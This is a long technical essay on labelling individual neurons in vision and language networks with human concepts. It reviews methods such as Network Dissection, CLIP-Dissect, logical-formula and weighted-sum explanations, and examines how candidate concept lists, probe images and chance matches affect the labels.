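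AlphaZero also provides some of the best evidence for convergence on human concepts. Its training included no human games and no reward for human-like play. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. A method that used no human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. However, the deeper layers have to produce a move and may discard information that isn't used for this, so the lower accuracy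 does not show that they contain other coherent concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues reply to the convergence argument in their position paper by arguing that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. That does not necessarily follow, since a machine could also play better by calculating further with familiar concepts. The queen sacrifice suggests a middle position, in which the machine shares many basic concepts with people but differs in when it applies them and how it combines them. Even if people and machines shared every concept, not every neuron would have a name, because a network can represent a familiar concept across many neurons.

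### Telling "no word" from "no pattern"

When no label fits a neuron, researchers need other evidence that it tracks a pattern. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that in one transformer, nearly three quarters of a unit's response fell on tokens that no concept explained. The paper rules out six explanations, including sampling noise and a mixture of several smaller concepts. The unexplained response was reproducible and appeared to be a single pattern, which suggests that the unit tracks something people have no word for. But the analysis looked for concepts shared by groups of tokens, and the paper leaves open whether the unexplained response depends on word structure, spelling or position, which people can describe in words.

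A more direct test leaves out labels. Researchers can show people some inputs that activate the neuron and some that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. They can give the same task to a separately trained model.

| Can people sort new inputs? | Can a separate model? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and they can explain how | Yes | A recognisable pattern, perhaps without a short name |
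| Yes, but they can't explain how | Yes | A pattern that people can learn but not describe |
| No | Yes | A pattern that people can't perceive, or need more practice to learn |
| No | No | No pattern, or one that needs more examples |

The grandmaster study was a test of this kind, but it used moves instead of sorting. Zimmermann and colleagues' image comparisons are also similar, but they cover only the top and bottom of a neuron's activation range. A researcher would also need ordinary inputs and inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the neuron inactive.

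Even if people can learn to sort a neuron's inputs, the neuron may respond to more than one pattern. For example, people could easily learn to sort the inputs of a neuron that responds to dogs and cars. To check for this, researchers could divide the activating inputs into groups of similar-looking items, teach people with one group and test them on another. People taught only with dogs would not learn to recognise the cars, whereas people taught with coins should be better at recognising other metal discs that have a raised rim.

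A model's success is even weaker evidence on its own, because a neuron's activation is a fixed function of the input, and a large enough model with enough examples could learn to imitate even a neuron with random weights. A fairer test compares how many examples the model needs for the real neuron and for a random one. A person can also succeed by chance, since someone who guesses will sort at least 15 of 20 inputs correctly about 2% of the time.

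Whether the sorting fails depends on who does it. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts. If they had tested club players and found no improvement, they might have concluded that there was nothing to learn.

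## Choosing the list of candidate concepts

The choice of candidate set limits what an automatic method can find, just as the choice of players limited what Schut and colleagues could find. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe a neuron in a scene-classification network that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. Their candidate set had no entry for either, so the method labeled the neuron "trade name, brand name, brand, marque".

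### Lists that come with the images

For several years, the image dataset determined the list of candidate concepts. Network Dissection can test only the 1,197 concepts in Broden, because it needs labels marking which pixels show each one. To add "shop window", someone would have to go through the whole collection and outline every shop window. The segmentation model in the 2020 revision had a similar limit, because it recognised only the concepts in its own training data.

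With an ontology, which is a hierarchy of concepts, researchers can derive new annotations from existing ones. It records that every cat is an animal, so a researcher with annotated cats also has some annotated animals. Dalal and colleagues' hierarchy is very large, with about 2 million classes. Researchers can derive annotations only for broader concepts this way, because the label "cat" doesn't distinguish Siamese cats from others.

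### CLIP-Dissect step by step

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) separated the list of candidate concepts from the images. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained together on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training makes the two embeddings similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't. CLIP can therefore rate how well any phrase fits any picture.

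The method has three steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of all probe images and all candidate concepts. Multiply each image embedding by each concept embedding (as an inner product) and enter the results in a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept.
2. Run the network under study on the same images. For each neuron, record one number per image, the average of its activation map.
3. Compare the neuron's activations with every column of the matrix, and label the neuron with the concept whose column is most similar.

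With 10,000 images and 20,000 words, the matrix has 200 million entries, but the same matrix can be used for every neuron. Adding a concept such as "shop window" adds one column.

Cosine similarity would be the obvious way to compare the columns. Oikarinen and Weng found that it worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Another option is to look only at B, the set of images that activate the neuron most:

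score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

CLIP's ratings give the probability that concept t fits each image, and p(t | B) is the product of these probabilities over the images in B. The second term penalises concepts that are likely for images in general, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose B contains two images. "Animal" has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for them, and "dog" has 0.4 and 0.3. The products are 0.20 and 0.12, so "animal" fits the two images better. But suppose the general probabilities are 0.2 for "animal" and 0.02 for "dog", and λ is 1. Then "animal" scores log 1 = 0 and "dog" scores log 6 ≈ 1.8, so the label is "dog".

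The version that worked best gives each image a probability of belonging to B, rather than drawing a sharp boundary between images inside and outside it. An image that certainly belongs counts as before, and one that certainly doesn't adds nothing. Pictures of dogs that leave the neuron inactive therefore hardly count against "dog", so the score reflects precision much more than recall.

Oikarinen and Weng compared their method, CLIP-Dissect, with Network Dissection on the output neurons of a scene classifier, whose correct labels are the names of the scenes. They restricted the test to the 267 scenes that are also Broden concepts and gave both methods the same images and concept list. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons exactly right without using the annotations, while Network Dissection used them and got 44%. CLIP-Dissect therefore missed the correct label for about two neurons in five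 even though it was on the list, so a missing concept is only one reason for a wrong label.

### More words or better words

The same researchers measured how the list affects the labels chosen for the output neurons of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the network, images and method the same. Each score below is the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the chosen label and the true class name, so identical names would score 1.

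| Candidate set | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden concepts (about 1,200) | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names (1,000) | 0.97 |

Longer lists of common words helped somewhat, but the shortest list in the table did far better than any of the others because it consisted of the correct answers. Nobody has such a list for hidden neurons, but the result still shows that a long general list can achieve little if it lacks the right entries. Many ImageNet classes, such as "sea lion", have names of two or more words, so a list of single words can't contain them.

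In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each concept list was used to label features. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP's image network and labelled the features with CLIP-Dissect. The labels covered 96% of Broden's concepts, 62% of the list of 3,000 common words and 28% of the list of 20,000. They covered 73% and 55% of two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, even though the training images came from ImageNet. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder fails to represent many concepts that users might want.

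Low coverage may be partly due to the lists. The 20,000 common words include "an" and "is", which no picture can show. And if each feature gets only its best label, "sofa" can always score higher than "couch", so "couch" never appears. High coverage is not very informative either, because 65,536 features labeled at random would use practically every Broden concept and about 96% of the 20,000 words.

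### Lists written for one task

Researchers can also ask a language model to write a list for a particular task, for instance by asking which visible features distinguish each kind of dog. The entries can be phrases such as "long silky red coat". It is best to treat such a list as a draft, because the language model's answers reflect how people describe the classes, and the network may have learned something else, such as the typical background. The list may also include properties that don't show in a photograph, such as a dog's temperament.

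Specialists can write the list. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) worked with two radiologists on a list for networks that read mammograms (breast X-rays). They collected 369 terms from the standard vocabulary for mammography reports, from descriptions of findings and from the radiologists, ranging from parts of the breast to interpretations and follow-up. The researchers also included 394 everyday words for colours, materials, objects and nature, so that a neuron could get a non-medical label.

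Salahuddin and colleagues also had to change the matching model. Ordinary CLIP was probably trained on few mammograms, so its ratings for terms such as "calcification" would mean little. They used Mammo-CLIP, a similar model trained on mammograms and radiology reports.

With this list, a network trained on mammograms matched more medical terms than one trained on ordinary photographs. But each network was labelled using its own matching model, which makes the comparison less clear. For the network trained on photographs, this model combined an image network and a text network that had apparently been trained separately. That model may have been bad at linking mammograms to terms, in which case the difference is weak evidence about the neurons.

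For one neuron in the study, the five best labels all contained the word "calcification", and the five strongest images all showed calcifications. The images are better evidence than the labels, because the list has 79 terms related to calcification and the five labels may just be different names for the same finding. For another neuron, four of the five best labels mentioned implants, and four of the five strongest images showed them. But half of the 84 probe images showed implants, so five images picked at random would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time. Many neurons would therefore pass this check by chance.

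### The same neuron on different images

The label a neuron gets depends on the images used to test the candidate concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection on a scene classifier, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, two image collections in Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. For example, one neuron was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of the other differences were harmless, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

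Polysemantic neurons could explain this, since each collection might reveal a different concept that the same neuron responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that the label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other. Those low scores don't rule out polysemanticity, because IoU depends on how common a concept is in the collection. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

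Suppose a neuron is active on every dog and every pool table, and on nothing else. In a collection with 120 dogs and 4 pool tables, "dog" has an IoU of 120 ÷ 124 = 0.97 and "pool table" has 4 ÷ 124 = 0.03. In a collection with 5 dogs and 20 pool tables, the scores are 0.20 and 0.80, so the neuron's label changes from "dog" to "pool table". In the first collection, "pool table" falls below the threshold even though the neuron is active on every pool table.

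The problem also affects directions in activation space. The researchers used each collection to learn directions that detect 32 concepts. The directions detected their concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible advice, but few annotated collections exist, so anyone who depends on annotations has little choice.

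### Concepts that are hard to learn

Explaining a network's answer "bathroom" by the concept "bathtub" assumes that the network can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a ResNet18 network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the score for how common each concept is.

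The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. For a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

These low scores are a good reason to doubt that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising its screen door. They are weaker evidence about single neurons, because a small object could have little effect on features that describe a whole image even if some channel responds to it at the right location. A neuron's label can also be correct when the concept is harder to learn than a class. For example, the label "cup" can be correct even if cups are harder to recognise than kitchens, as long as the layer contains enough information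 to detect cups.

The same study tested, with 125 participants, how many concepts people can handle. Those who saw concepts had to mark which ones were present in a photograph. The explanation then combined their answers into a prediction of which of four classes the network had chosen.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that participants recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
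| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Participants who saw example images instead of concepts got 60.0% right and needed only 11.6 seconds. When participants were asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest a limit of 32 concepts.

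This limit applies to the number of concepts in one explanation, not the number of candidates. A person who reads the label "dog" doesn't have to think about the other 19,999 candidates. The limit matters more for labels that combine many concepts.

### Outlines without annotators

CLIP-Dissect uses one number per image, so it can't check whether a neuron is active on the dog or on the sofa behind it. La Rosa and Gilpin also allowed any words as concepts, but went back to comparing locations. They used an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes an image and any list of phrases and assigns each pixel to the phrase that fits it best. Its outlines replace human annotations, and the rest of the method is much like Network Dissection, except that a label may combine up to three concepts. They also divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from low to high, and labelled each range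 separately.

They first tested whether the model's outlines were good enough. They used ADE20K's images and list of concepts to test 512 neurons of a scene classifier, first with human annotations and then with the model's outlines. The average IoU was similar, and in the highest range it was slightly better with the model's outlines (0.079 against 0.070).

The labels were less similar. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. The high agreement at the low end is weak evidence of similarity, because the search tends to return default labels there when nothing fits. At the highest activations, which usually matter most for a label, almost half of the concepts depended on who or what had drawn the outlines.

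Some of these differences are trivial. One neuron was labelled "CD player" with human annotations and "video player" with the model's, probably for the same kind of object. Others arose because the segmentation model made errors, such as often mistaking vertical tanks for arcade machines. The researchers attribute the mismatch for 12% of the concepts to differences in granularity or inconsistent annotation. For another 17%, the mismatched concepts appeared together in more than half of the relevant images. For 19%, they appeared together less often or not at all, so they are hard to dismiss as two names for the same thing.

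### The bird classifier

The method is mainly meant for networks whose training domain has no suitable annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a network that identifies bird species. Their list contained species, colours, shapes, body parts and combinations such as "blue bird's wing". They compared it with two alternatives. One used ADE20K's annotated scenes, which are mostly not about birds. The other used bird photographs and a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday objects.

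In one study, 100 participants rated the labels from 1 to 5 for relevance and alignment. Relevance was how many of a label's concepts would help to tell the classes apart, and alignment was how many were visible in the regions that activated the neuron.

| Images and list | Relevance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes with their annotated concepts | 1.51 | 3.17 |
| Bird photographs with a fixed everyday list | 2.59 | 3.83 |
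| Bird photographs with the bird list | 4.30 | 3.32 |

The difference in relevance is large because the ADE20K labels included "pool table" and "car", which don't help explain how the network distinguishes birds. But a high relevance score doesn't mean that a label is correct. "Blue bird's wing" is relevant to identifying birds even if the neuron responds to something else, so a list of bird terms will score well almost regardless of whether the labels are correct.

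Alignment is closer to what we want to know, and by that measure the bird list was only slightly better than the mismatched one. The fixed list did best, largely because its usual label was "bird", which is true of every picture in the collection. The highest activations give better evidence for the bird list. Its average IoU there was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for ADE20K and 0.029 for the fixed list. The comparison with ADE20K changed both the list and the images, so we can't separate their effects.

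### Adding the missing concept

The neuron with the "trade name" label shows how a researcher can repair a list. La Rosa and Gilpin compare two groups of images that activate the neuron. The concept in question is present in the first group, while the part of the label they trust doesn't apply to the second. If the images in the second group have something in common, the list may lack a word for it.

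For this neuron, the missing concepts seemed to be "shop" and "shop window". The researchers added them, ran the segmentation model again and repeated the search. The new concepts entered the label, and the IoU rose from 0.093. The user changes only the list, not the label, so a wrong guess should do little harm. If the neuron doesn't respond to the new concept, an existing one will still score higher.

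However, a rise in IoU is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers looked at the images to choose the new words, and the search picks whatever fits those images best. The example would be more convincing if the new label also fitted better on images that nobody had used to choose it.

Adding a concept to the list can also change the labels of other neurons. The segmentation model must assign every pixel to one phrase, so adding "shop window" may take pixels away from "building". In experiments, the researchers noticed changes only in concepts that a label excludes, such as "car" in "cat and not car", but they expect larger changes when an added concept substantially improves the list.

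Under the same rule, a pixel with no suitable phrase gets an unsuitable one. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore added "background" and "other" to each part of the bird list and ignored the pixels assigned to them. They also advise against putting "animal" and "cat" in the same list, because both are correct for a cat but the model can assign only one to each pixel. Instead, they use separate lists for different levels of detail and segment the images once for each list.

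### What makes a good list

The studies suggest five criteria, each of which a researcher can check before trusting the labels.

| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The list covers the network's training domain | Compare it with the class names, captions or reports in the training data, and inspect activating images that no label covers |
| It has the right level of detail | For each winning label, test a broader and a narrower term |
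| Its concepts appear in the probe images | Count the images that show each concept, and add images where there are too few |
| It has few near-synonyms | Look for concepts with nearly identical outlines or matrix columns |
| The network can learn its concepts | Train a linear classifier on the layer's activations and test it on new images |

A concept that appears in only a few probe images is hard to test reliably. If a concept appears in four images and the neuron is active on three of them, the 95% confidence interval for how often the neuron is active on images of that concept runs from about 19% to 99%. CLIP-Dissect can even assign a concept that appears in none of the images, because CLIP scores every phrase against every image. Such a label may be correct, but the researcher needs new images to check it.

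Near-synonyms are a smaller problem if we only want to know roughly what a neuron responds to. They cause more trouble when researchers count distinct labels, compare two methods or treat several similar labels as independent evidence. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to merge them using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. When two versions of a label disagreed, they looked for a shared broader term that wasn't too general and replaced the narrower terms with it. Three rounds of this reduced ADE20K's 150 concepts to 101.

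This procedure missed "cushion" and "pillow" because WordNet has no suitable broader term for them. Comparing their matrix columns would probably have caught the pair. But columns can also be similar because two things often occur together, as knives and forks do, or because one concept includes the other. In the earlier example, merging "bulldog" into "dog" would turn the clear bulldog detector back into a vague dog detector.

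To test whether a concept is learnable, the classifier should use activations from the layer under study, because a concept that is hard to detect from another network's features may be easy to detect from this layer's. If the classifier fails despite plenty of examples, the concept is unlikely to be a good label for any neuron in the layer. Success is weaker evidence that some neuron matches the concept, since the information may be spread over many neurons.

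The criteria can conflict, because better coverage usually requires a longer list, which tends to include more near-synonyms and rare concepts. One compromise is to start with a specialist list, add general words for backgrounds and possible shortcuts, and remove any concepts that fail the checks. The general words are worth keeping even if they seem irrelevant to the task, because a neuron in a bird classifier might respond to lakes, and nobody would discover this if "water" were not on the list.

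### Selecting the list automatically

La Rosa and Gilpin have no method for finding the best list for a given task and leave that to future research, but parts of the job are already automatic. When their search can use several levels of detail, it picks the level that fits each neuron best. The WordNet procedure merges concepts with little human help, although the researchers had to correct a few entries by hand. People still have to notice missing concepts, such as "shop window".

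Kulkarni and colleagues change the units instead of the list. They remove autoencoder features with low scores and train new units for concepts that the user wants but the remaining features lack. This guarantees that every concept on the list has a unit intended for it, but it doesn't show what the network's original neurons respond to.

Other methods have no fixed list and let a model write the description. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that their labels were chosen as the best explanation more than twice as often as those of the strongest competing method. Such a model could also propose entries for a list, for example by describing images that activate a neuron but don't fit its current label.

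An automatic procedure would also need a rule for when to stop. If it kept every concept that raised a neuron's IoU on the probe images, the list would keep growing, because among enough candidates some will fit better by chance. It would be safer to divide the images into two sets, use one to propose new concepts, and keep a concept only if it also improves the fit on the other.

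## Compound descriptions and matches by chance

Compound labels such as "wheel or coin" can describe polysemantic neurons that no single concept fits. But combining concepts turns a list of 1,000 into far more than 1,000 candidate labels, so a compound label may fit better only because more candidates were tried.

### Logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula covers every pixel that shows water or a river, except the blue ones. The score is still the IoU between the area the formula covers and the area where the neuron is active.

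There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with OR, AND or AND NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It extends those in the same way until the formulas reach a maximum length.

They applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, with 1,105 candidate concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that neuron includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

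Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A formula with OR can name each of those concepts instead of only one. Of the other 88 neurons, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belonged together, and ten detected a narrower version of a listed concept, like the neuron for water that isn't blue.

The remaining 28 neurons each responded to a visual pattern that the words in the formula didn't reveal. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images all showed vertical rails, which weren't on the list. Someone who read only the formulas would probably have called these neurons polysemantic too, raising the share from 31% to 53%. An OR between unrelated words can mean that the neuron responds to several things, or that the list lacks the one thing it responds to.

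Some formulas also predicted how changes to an image would affect the classifier's answer. One neuron that supported the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This result is better evidence than an IoU score, but it comes from a few chosen examples.

Neurons also seemed more specialised when they were labelled with longer formulas. Only 42% of single-concept labels belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97% of labels with three concepts and 100% of those with ten. But longer formulas allow far more possible labels, so even similar neurons would rarely get identical ones. For example, three neurons shared the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two shared "sink OR toilet OR countertop", and the count treats these as different concepts.

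### A formula for each activation range

Mu and Andreas explained only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges of similar values. For each range, they searched for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched the places where the activation fell in that range.

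A polysemantic neuron can have a different description in each activation range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. In networks with ReLU, lower activations often corresponded to general concepts such as sky or buildings, and higher ones to more specific objects.

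La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across five activation ranges and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in at least one range. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations, but checking five ranges gives five chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range had an independent 31% chance, we would expect 84% of neurons to respond to unrelated concepts in at least one. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that the judgement is subjective.

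### The same formula for almost every neuron

The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and fell steadily to 0.09 in the highest. Yet the labels in the lowest range were the least informative, because many neurons there got the same few formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to part of nearly every photograph.

La Rosa and colleagues then ran the search on untrained networks, whose weights are still random. It returned formulas of this kind for all five ranges. The researchers call them default labels because the search returns them when activations have no particular relation to the concepts. In a sample of 128 neurons from a trained ReLU network, default labels made up 93% of the labels in the lowest range, 37% in the next, 1% in the middle and none in the top two.

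In a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the middle range had the most default labels, at 95%, while the lowest and highest ranges had 5% each. So default labels are associated with activations near zero rather than with low activations in general.

Default labels can score well because they cover a large area. In the lowest activation range, the average label covered 54% of the places where the neuron's activation fell within that range, and those places made up 34% of the label's area. If the range took up a random 34% of all pixels and the label applied to 54%, they would overlap on about 18% of pixels and together cover about 70%, for an IoU of 0.26. The reported score of 0.27 may therefore not be evidence of any relation between neuron and label.

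The same thing can happen with text. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. One of its neurons had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that holds if the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most sentence pairs satisfy this formula. A label that fits every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a neuron active on 59% of pairs would score about as well with the label "any pair". Mu and Andreas list this neuron as unclear, although it scores higher than another neuron (0.465) that clearly responds to "nobody".

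A default label means that the method found no specific match. The neuron may still respond to a concept that is missing from the list, or to a listed concept only in another range. In the ReLU network, none of the 128 neurons had a default label in its highest range, so none looked like an untrained neuron in every range.

### Weighted sums

A formula is either true or false at each location, but a neuron's activation varies in strength. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum:

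predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet) + …

P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog, and w₁ is this neuron's weight for that concept. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each concept separately.

To find the weights, the researchers first fit a weighted sum of all the concepts on the list, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then build a shorter sum by adding one promising concept at a time. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another one would improve the prediction too little.

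For a polysemantic neuron, the weights can show which concept activates it more strongly. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If the weights were 2 for snow and 0.8 for dogs, the predicted activation would be 2 for a picture of snow, 0.8 for a dog and 2.8 for a dog in snow. The formula "snow OR dog" would treat all three alike. But a weighted sum can't express every formula. For "water AND NOT blue", weights of 1 for water and −1 for blue correctly give blue water 0, but they give a blue car −1 when it should also get 0.

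Oikarinen and Weng wanted to cover the whole range of activations because the strongest ones account for little of a neuron's effect. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image, in either direction. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. The half of the images that activated it least accounted for 23%, so activations with uninformative labels may still affect the network's output.

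The researchers fitted the sums on 70% of the probe images and tested them on another 20%. A second SigLIP model predicted the activations from the descriptions alone. For ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. The new descriptions could contain more concepts, but extra concepts that fitted the first 70% of images by chance wouldn't help on the test images.

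A correlation of 0.38 still leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's activation with the prediction and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the better descriptions miss most of what these neurons do.

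### How a long "or" formula can fit by chance

If a complete search scores formulas on the same images that guided it, raising the maximum length can't lower the best score, because the search can still return the best shorter formula. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts and about 5 × 10³⁴ of up to ten, counting different orders separately.

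Beam search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. They found that when the annotated concepts overlapped, 10–40% of beam-search formulas did not have the highest possible IoU. But a more thorough search also finds more matches by chance, so a higher IoU on the same images doesn't make a formula a better explanation.

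La Rosa and Gilpin also rewrite IoU in a form that makes the effect of each operator easier to see:

IoU = hits ÷ (active area + extras)

A place where the formula holds is a hit if the neuron is active there and an extra if it is inactive. AND keeps only the places where both concepts are present, and AND NOT removes those places. OR adds every place where the new concept is present, so it usually adds both hits and extras.

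An OR that adds h hits and e extras raises the IoU if h ÷ e is larger than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, a new concept needs only slightly more than one hit for every 20 extras. So a concept can improve the score even if the neuron is inactive almost everywhere the concept appears.

Suppose a neuron is active on a random 100 of 10,000 patches, and the list contains 1,000 concepts that each appear on four patches. About 39 of these concepts will overlap with the neuron's activity by chance, nearly all of them on a single patch. Each alone has an IoU of about 0.01. If we join ten of them with OR, the formula matches 10 of the neuron's active patches and 30 others, for an IoU of 10 ÷ 130 = 0.08. Joining all 39 raises the IoU to 0.18. But on another 10,000 patches, the ten-concept formula would get an IoU of about 0.003.

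A long formula can also fit a real pattern without explaining it. The formula for the neuron that responds to sports fields is mostly a list of examples, and the reader has to supply the idea of a sports field. Without that idea, nobody could predict how the neuron responds to a kind of field that isn't listed.

Researchers can check an OR formula by testing each part separately on images that the search didn't use. If "wheel or coin" is right, the neuron should activate on new pictures of wheels without coins and on new pictures of coins without wheels. A single score for the whole formula could be high even if one part doesn't activate the neuron.

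### A limit on chance matches

A simple bound shows how far off scores can be when there are many candidates. It is easiest to derive for accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent.

For one concept fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. It states that the accuracy measured on n independent inputs differs from the true accuracy by more than t with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of C candidates is at most C times as large. If we set 2C exp(−2nt²) equal to an acceptable error probability d and solve for t, we get:

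t = √( ln(2C ÷ d) ÷ 2n )

With probability at least 1 − d, every estimate is then within t of its true value. The same formula works for recall if n is the number of inputs that contain the concept. The table uses d = 0.05.

| Number of candidates | Margin for accuracy, 10,000 inputs | Margin for recall, 20 inputs with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.023 | 0.52 |
| 2 million | 0.030 | 0.67 |
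| 12 billion (formulas of up to three concepts) | 0.037 | 0.82 |
| 5 × 10³⁴ (formulas of up to ten concepts) | 0.065 | over 1 |

Longer lists widen the margin slowly because C appears inside a logarithm. To estimate recall to within 0.1, we need 539 inputs with the concept for a list of 1,200 labels and 910 for a list of 2 million, so a list about 1,700 times as long needs only 1.7 times as many examples. Rare concepts widen the margin much more because they have few examples. With 20 examples, even a single label proposed in advance has a margin of 0.30.

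The narrow margins for accuracy are less reassuring than they seem because accuracy, like the coverage of "paper_towels, jar", can be high for a poor label when positive examples are rare. If a concept appears in 20 of 10,000 inputs, replacing it with a label that never applies changes the accuracy by at most 0.002, far less than the margin of 0.023.

The bound also assumes the inputs are independent. Neighbouring pixels aren't, so n should be closer to the number of images than to the number of pixels. C must include every label the search could have returned, so the bound doesn't cover labels added after looking at the images, such as "shop window".

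### Margins for other measures

Yan and colleagues derive this bound within a general theory that also covers IoU and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it, so 0.5 means chance. They guarantee that the winning label's true score is at most 2t below that of the best label on the list.

For each measure, only some inputs help narrow the margin. Suppose a concept appears in 20 of 10,000 inputs and the neuron is active on 100, including 10 of those 20. With 1,200 candidates, the margins are as follows.

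| Measure | Number that replaces n | Value here | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All inputs | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | Inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present | 110 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | Inputs with the concept × share of inputs without it | about 20 | 0.52 |
| Recall | Inputs with the concept | 20 | 0.52 |

The measured IoU would be 10 ÷ 110 = 0.09, less than half its margin. If the concept appeared in half of all inputs instead, the margin for AUROC would fall to 0.046.

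Yan and colleagues checked the theory with simulated data. For a common concept, AUROC became accurate with less data than IoU, precision or recall. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, AUROC and recall were much worse than IoU and precision. Accuracy did best in both cases. They suggest choosing the measure to suit the data, or collecting more data.

Choosing a measure only because its error is small is risky. In the rare-concept simulation, the neuron was active on 5% of all inputs and 90% of those with the concept. The true IoU was only 0.018, so an estimate could have a small absolute error and still be several times too high. Using more examples of the concept is safer.

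### Sets of labels instead of one

If two labels have nearly the same score, a slightly different set of probe images may change the winner. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the probe images, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and label the neuron again on this dataset. They do this 100 times, then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

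For example, if "dog" wins 60 runs, "bulldog" 30, "puppy" 6 and "fur" 4, the set contains the first three.

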